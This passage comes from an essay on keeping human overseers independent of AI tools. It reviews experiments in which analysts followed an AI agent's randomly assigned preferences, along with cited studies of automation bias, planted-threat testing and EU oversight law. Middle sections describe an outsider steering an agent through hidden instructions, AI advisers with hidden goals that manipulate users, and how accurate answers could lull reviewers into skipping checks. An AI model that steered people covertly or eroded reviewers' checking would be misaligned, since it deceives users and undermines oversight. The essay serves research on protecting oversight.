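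Farms chose whether to sign up, which makes the effect of the advice hard to estimate. If better-run farms were more likely to join, the farms that joined would have had higher yields even without the advice. Participants had to make four decisions about how to do the analysis before reaching a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options from Anthropic's summary. The table adds a typical argument for each option.

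| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per dollar of operating costs, because a bigger harvest may not be worth the extra spending | Yield per hectare, because it measures output directly |
| How to compare farms | Compare productivity levels, adjusting for known differences such as farm size, because the two groups may have been on different trends | Compare changes over time ("difference-in-differences"), because this removes lasting differences that nobody measured |
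| Which farms to cover | All members, because the board is deciding about all of them | Enrolled farms, because only they received the advice |
| How to weight farms | By production, because this reflects the cooperative's total output | Equally, because each member counts the same |

These choices can decide whether the service meets the board's threshold. Suppose advice raises yield per hectare by 5% but also raises costs by 3%. Yield per dollar rises by about 2%, so the service passes on one measure and fails on the other. Or suppose nine small farms each gain 5%, while one large farm that grows half the crop gains nothing. The average gain is 4.5% if every farm counts equally and 2.5% if farms are weighted by production.

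The comparison method can matter just as much. If enrolled farms were 4% more productive than other farms before the service began and 6% more productive afterwards, difference-in-differences gives an estimated effect of about 2%. Comparing levels could give an estimate of up to 6%, depending on how much of the gap is explained by known differences between the farms.

### How often the agent's preference prevailed

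On these four decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The main measure of the agent's influence was

effect = share choosing an option when the agent favours it − share choosing it when the agent favours the other

If people follow the agent 86% of the time whichever way the coin lands, the effect is 86% − 14%, or 72 percentage points. An effect of zero would mean the agent's preference made no difference, and an effect of 100 would mean it determined every choice.

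| What the researchers tested | Effect of the agent's preference, in percentage points | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of option on the four analytical decisions | +72 | Below 0.001 |
| Abandoning a side already taken on those decisions | +53 | Below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that the participant's own estimate did not support | +23 | 0.110 |

In the simple model from the first section, an effect of 72 points means *r* was about 0.72. That is slightly higher than the two-thirds implied by Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, although the analysts here were professionals working in their own specialty. 凤凰网 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect. However, a sample of 50 could easily miss moderate differences.

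Participants often gave the agent little resistance to overcome. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side. In 39%, participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The researchers think many had no opinion yet. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, in which the first figure or proposal people hear pulls their later judgments towards it.

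That explanation doesn't cover people who had already taken a side. When the agent disagreed with them, they switched 60% of the time. The 53-point effect implies that they switched only about 7% of the time when it agreed. These figures probably rest on few decisions. If participants spoke first in 23% of the 200 analytical decisions, that is about 46 decisions, and the agent would have disagreed in roughly half of them.

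### A small effect on the final recommendation

The agent's preference for extending or discontinuing the service had no statistically significant effect on participants' recommendations. An experiment with 50 people would often fail to detect a real effect of 17 points, so the preference may still have had a modest influence. Participants could also check the recommendation by comparing their own estimate with the board's threshold, but they had no benchmark for deciding whether to weight farms by production.

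But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on those four decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. So a participant could carefully check that the recommendation followed from the estimate and still reach the one that the agent's randomly assigned preferences favored. The 82% result needs to be replicated, because an unplanned analysis of so few people can make a pattern look stronger than it is.

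### Why measures of overreliance do not apply

Measuring overreliance requires a correct answer, but there is none for whether to count farms equally or weight them by production. Unaided accuracy, aided accuracy and the tool's own accuracy are therefore undefined. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that research on overreliance usually assumes someone can tell which decisions were right.

Random assignment avoids this problem. Coin flips decided whether each participant's agent favoured yield per hectare or yield per dollar, so the two groups should have been similar on average. If the groups then chose differently, the agent's preference was the cause, and nobody has to decide which group was right. This method measures how much people deferred, but not whether deferring did any harm.

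The effect is also visible only across many analyses. Suppose that analysts working alone would split evenly between two measures, and that 86% choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it. The steering would be obvious across 100 reports, but each report would contain a reasonable choice with a reasonable argument for it. Reviewers can catch a wrong answer by testing it or checking it against a source, but a steered report may contain no mistakes.

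A reviewer could still repeat the analysis with each of the 16 combinations of the four choices. If half the results favoured extending the service and half favoured ending it, the board would learn that the recommendation depended on those choices, but not who had really made them. Turner, a professional data analyst, concludes that analysts should be able to explain why their choices fit the question and how the alternatives might change the result.

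### What participants said about their choices

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick reports that nobody suspected the agent's preferences had been set in advance, and that people who had followed all of those preferences were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

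Leaving the agent out was not necessarily dishonest. The researchers had asked for reasons, and someone persuaded by an argument may naturally give it without naming its source. But a manager reading the explanation will probably take it as evidence that the analyst weighed the options independently.

People may also be unaware of the influence or unwilling to admit it. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, yet the prices swayed their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it and attributed their valuations to the property's features and their professional judgment.

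Records of who made a decision may have a similar gap. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and credited people with about 70% of planning decisions, which include the choice of approach. In the farm experiment, the analyst also made the final choice, but the agent's preference usually determined that choice. A transcript in which an analyst says "let's use yield per hectare" would not show what the analyst would have said to an agent that favoured the other measure.

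### Reasons to defer

Deferring to the agent may have been sensible. Both options were defensible and its arguments were honest, so someone with no strong view lost no accuracy by accepting them. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. The data and the cooperative were also invented, so participants had little reason to argue over how to weight farms. People might resist more when they know the subject and the result affects them.

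Analyses done with the agent also seemed better. Only 6% had serious errors in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and the median time was 65 minutes rather than 90. But the coin flips decided only which options the agent favoured, not who worked with it, so the two groups may have differed in skill or effort.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from 20 professionals who all used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Participants who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task into parts and examine the agent's work. The study was small, and participants chose how much to delegate, so it does not show that delegating caused the invalid solutions.

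Even if the agent reduces errors, it would not make analysts' choices more independent. A cooperative that hired an analyst for competent calculations would be better off with the agent, but one that wanted a second opinion on what to measure might get the agent's opinion presented as the analyst's.

The agent in this experiment was also more one-sided than an ordinary one might be, because it was instructed to argue for a particular option. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. The study covers a single task, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so early results could more easily have shaped the plan. The late registration is unlikely to account for an effect as large as 72 points, but it is another reason for caution about the weaker results.

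### Preferences that nobody assigned

An agent can favour one option even when nobody has assigned it a preference. In runs with no assigned preferences, the agent made the same five choices 91% of the time. Many teams using the same model may therefore reach the same conclusion for the same reasons, without any of them making a mistake, and readers could take this for independent agreement. The researchers warn that such a false consensus could weaken reviews of AI safety, among other work.

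The wording of a question can also influence an agent's analysis. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which agents analysed the same numbers labelled as data on different topics. The agents reached a positive conclusion most often when it matched the model's prior beliefs about the topic, and least often when it contradicted them.

Simply telling an agent what to believe may have less effect. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers gave two coding agents data on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Human researchers' prior beliefs had strongly affected their estimates on this question. Instructing the agents to hold an anti-immigration view moved each one's average estimate only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The farm experiment's instructions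 were more specific, telling the agent which option to support on each decision.

### If an outsider set the preference

No one in the farm experiment had a stake in the result, so applying it to an outsider who does is inference. Suppose the company that sells the advice service could write the agent's hidden instructions. It would want the cooperative to extend the service, but the agent would not need to lie or even recommend an extension. The company could instruct the agent to favour whichever measure, comparison, set of farms and weighting gave the highest estimate, and leave the analyst to compare that estimate with the board's threshold.

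An outsider who chose the agent's four preferences could affect the recommendation more than the coin flips did, by making all four push the estimate in the same direction. If one option in each decision raises the estimate and the other lowers it, independent coin flips all push the same way only one time in eight and partly cancel out the rest of the time. If analysts followed each preference 86% of the time, independently of the others, they would adopt all four in about 55% of analyses and at least three in about 90%.

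The outsider would face obstacles absent from the experiment. They would need to know the data well enough to predict which options would help, and the board might have specified the measure in advance. A colleague who knew farming might also object to a choice that a newcomer would accept.

An outsider, however, would not have to keep the agent honest or limit it to defensible options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden goal of steering people towards a worse option, such as a product with a hard-to-cancel subscription. These advisers increased the share of people who preferred a worse option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones.

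Most people still found these advisers helpful. In the financial decisions, 87% said the adviser with only the hidden goal was helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. Adding explicit manipulation tactics did not reliably increase the adviser's influence. However, the decisions were hypothetical, and some participants said without prompting that they had noticed a possible ulterior motive. The analysts in the farm experiment had less to notice, because their agent argued honestly for options that a competent colleague might also have chosen.

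## Measures to keep overseers independent of their tools

The analysts in the farm experiment mostly followed a coin flip and then explained the result as their own judgment. People who don't notice a tool's influence can hardly decide to resist it, so most protective measures change the conditions they work under. Some change what the tool shows, such as the arguments for both answers and the merged highlights described earlier, which helped modestly at best. Others slow people down, make answers easier to check, train people, or test them on the job.

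### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing makes people think for themselves before they can accept the tool's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of it with 199 online workers. Each worker looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap and gave reasons, but it misidentified the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

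In one forcing design, people answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and others had no AI. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove in each condition.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
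|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Copied the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs cut overreliance by a quarter but recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to the AI's mistakes. Their users' accuracy was 27%, far below the 49% of people working unaided. The designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show which is best. In the heart-sound experiment, however, answering first did not protect the physicians.

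Overall accuracy barely changed, apparently because forcing also made people less willing to take good advice. When the AI was right, people were right on about 72% of meals if they saw its explanation at once, and on about 67% with forcing. By these rough figures, derived from the table, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the tool is wrong on more than about a fifth of cases. A manager who judged forcing by average accuracy with a good tool would probably drop it, and would lose its protection on the cases an adversary has chosen.

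Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off, in that people who did better on the AI's mistakes tended to trust the system less and want it less. But average ratings were close with and without forcing. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without it, and willingness to use the system often averaged 3.62 and 3.78. Both differences could be due to chance. People did find the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but that is a fairly mild drawback for a measure that more than tripled accuracy on the AI's mistakes.

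Forcing may also do less for the people who most need it. Among people who said they enjoy demanding mental work, it raised the share of perfect swaps on the AI's mistakes from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

### Making answers cheap to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice that people make by weighing effort against reward. On this view, an overseer checks an answer when

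effort of checking < believed chance that the tool is wrong × cost of a missed error

Suppose a reviewer can redo a calculation in ten minutes, and a missed error wastes 40 minutes later. If the reviewer believes the tool is wrong 5% of the time, accepting its answer unchecked loses two minutes on average (0.05 × 40). Redoing the work takes five times as long, so the reviewer accepts the answer. An explanation that takes one minute to verify makes checking worthwhile, but one that takes nine minutes does not. If the calculation takes only a minute to redo, the reviewer doesn't need an explanation.

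The researchers tested this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall.

The results mostly fit the theory. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not clearly affect overreliance. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were so tedious to follow that people did no better with them than with no explanation. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each solved maze also reduced overreliance. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

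This is good evidence that explanations can work, and it helps make sense of the many experiments in which they did not. But the AI's explanations in these mazes were always honest. The researchers deliberately avoided faulty explanations, so anyone who followed the route to the wall would find the mistake. A manipulated explanation could be just as easy to check and still leave out the decisive fact.

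The formula also suggests how an adversary could stop people from checking at all, because it depends on how often the reviewer *believes* the tool is wrong. If months of accurate answers lower that estimate from 5% to 1%, the reviewer expects to lose an average of only 0.4 minutes by accepting an answer unchecked, so even a one-minute check no longer seems worthwhile.

### Training physicians to question a language model

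Teaching people about AI's weaknesses is an obvious remedy and probably the easiest to introduce. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources. The researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases for half the physicians.

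Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time. Those given the flawed set scored 73.3% and were right 76.1% of the time, but these averages include the three cases without errors. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, its first-choice diagnosis was right on only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Physicians also did not have to use the AI, and NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% consulted it.

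Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to bad advice after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, and no unaided group, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. The older flight-simulator research did compare people with and without training, and a lesson on automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error it covered.

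### Testing overseers on the job

Airport screeners, who inspect X-ray images of cabin bags, almost never see a real bomb or gun, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software merges a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports a threat learns immediately whether it was planted. The software also records which planted threats were caught and missed, so airports can measure how well these overseers perform during ordinary work. With planted images, about 2% to 4% of bags appear to contain a threat, according to *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss centre for research on security screening.

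Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of planted threats on average. Earlier studies that they cite found rates of about 80% and 90%. These figures have consequences. At many airports, European rules mean that screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work. (A screener could also raise the rate by rejecting more bags, so it needs a count of false alarms beside it.)

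The 88% may overstate the screeners' performance, because some planted threats look fake. When 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation. For instance, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie in plain view where nobody would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images in which the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the method still serves its purpose, since most of the images looked realistic, but they warn that screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the threats.

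### How screeners respond to automated alarms

Screeners also use assistive tools, including software that draws a red frame around anything in a bag that might be explosive. In some countries, the screener then decides whether the alarm is right. According to CASRA's account of the experiment, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger tested 122 professional screeners with three simulated versions of such software (*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, 2020).

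| Version of the software | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Alarms that were right | Alarms that screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 86% | 20% | About 30% | 28% |
| Cautious | 60% | 5% | About 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | About 30% | 32% |

The last two columns match closely, which means screeners acted on alarms about as often as the alarms were right. They were also better than chance at picking the right ones. But with the sensitive version, they dismissed about half of the correct alarms for explosive material with no wires or detonator attached, which is hard to recognise by eye. The many false alarms had taught them to discount the software in the cases where they most needed it, which is the reverse of automation bias.

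Alarms are probably right even less often at a real checkpoint than in the experiment. Suppose one bag in 100 contains a real or simulated explosive. Out of 10,000 bags, the sensitive version would flag 86 of the 100 with explosives and 1,980 of the 9,900 without, so about 4% of its alarms would be right.

Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions when fewer than half of the alarms are correct, which in practice means sending every flagged bag to a second search. Screeners can then no longer dismiss an alarm, but they remain responsible for every bag the software does not flag. CASRA reports that this is practical if the software flags about 5% of bags, but not if it flags 20%.

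### When the alarm misses the threat

In one test, screeners found most of the complete bombs that their software missed. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) analysed the results of 99 professional screeners in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. The software flagged 75% of the complete bombs, and the screeners found 90% to 93% of all complete bombs, depending on the group. Even if they caught every flagged bomb, they must also have found at least 60% of the ones the software missed.

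The airport screeners appear to have coped fairly well when their software failed, though no group worked without it for comparison. The British breast-screening readers fared much worse when their tool missed a cancer. Several things could explain the difference, but the experiment does not show which of them mattered. The screeners had trained specifically to recognise bombs, knew how often the software missed them, and trusted it little (about 3 on a seven-point scale). Their airport also regularly tests its staff with planted threats.

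The software did cause trouble when its alarm framed a harmless object while a knife or gun lay elsewhere in the image of the bag. Screeners whose software made this mistake missed knives about eight percentage points more often, although they had read that it could happen. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was less clear. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some screeners stopped searching once they had dealt with the alarm, and expect the effect to be larger at real checkpoints, where threats are much rarer than in the test.

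A critique model could distract a reviewer in the same way. If it flags a clumsy variable name in a program that also has a security hole, the reviewer may fix the name and think the review is done. An adversary could include the small flaw on purpose.

### Planting errors among AI outputs

An organisation could copy the airports by slipping flawed answers, reports or programs into the work its reviewers see. It should then track catch rates separately for planted flaws that the assistive tool flags and those it misses, because the second rate is the one that reveals a catastrophic failure. The organisation could also adapt the airports' rule for alarms by requiring a reviewer to get a colleague's agreement before dismissing a critic's objection. A clean report from the critic would never be enough to approve the work.

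Planted items are less useful for measuring an individual's catch rate when that person reviews few items. If 2% of items are planted, a screener who inspects 500 bags a day sees ten planted threats daily, while a programmer who reviews ten changes a day sees one planted bug a week. After 50 planted bugs, or about a year, an observed catch rate of 88% would still be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 76% to 94%. Pooling the results gives a good estimate for a team but reveals little about any one person. Planting more bugs would help, but it would also waste more work and give a false impression of how common bugs are.

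Convincing fakes are also harder to make for code review than for baggage screening. Software can merge one picture of a gun into thousands of bag images, but someone has to write a bug to suit each program. A planted bug that the reviewer misses could reach customers unless the organisation removes it in time, whereas a planted gun exists only on the screen.

The most serious limitation of planted tests is that they contain only threats someone has already thought of. Screeners who catch 88% of the images in the library may catch far fewer devices of a new design. Reviewers could become good only at finding the kinds of bug their employer plants. A similar problem affected both CriticGPT and the probe in Wen and colleagues' study. A high catch rate on planted errors is therefore probably higher than the rate for manipulation in general. A low catch rate is more conclusive, because reviewers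 who miss known kinds of error are unlikely to do better with new ones.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override or stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The flight-simulator and physician experiments give little reason to rely on a warning or a training session to meet this last requirement.

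Article 15 requires high-risk systems themselves to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against corrupted training data and against inputs designed to make a model err.

Neither article expressly requires anyone to test the overseer and the tool together under manipulation. A developer could test its software on altered scans, test the display with radiologists on ordinary scans, and never learn what radiologists do when an altered scan gets past the software. Article 14 comes closest to requiring independent checks in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This protects against one person's carelessness, but a manipulated image could mislead both people.

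Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to those built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

Gaube and colleagues wrote their 2026 framework for designing oversight partly in response to Article 14. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to prevent it. They propose at least three layers of oversight. Some people correct individual outputs as they appear, others look for patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties.

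The layer of oversight that looks across cases could catch failures that individuals can't see, such as the sepsis model's poor record. Planted tests would also fit well there. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A hospital or software company can apply that standard to manipulation only by finding out what its own staff do when their tools are wrong.
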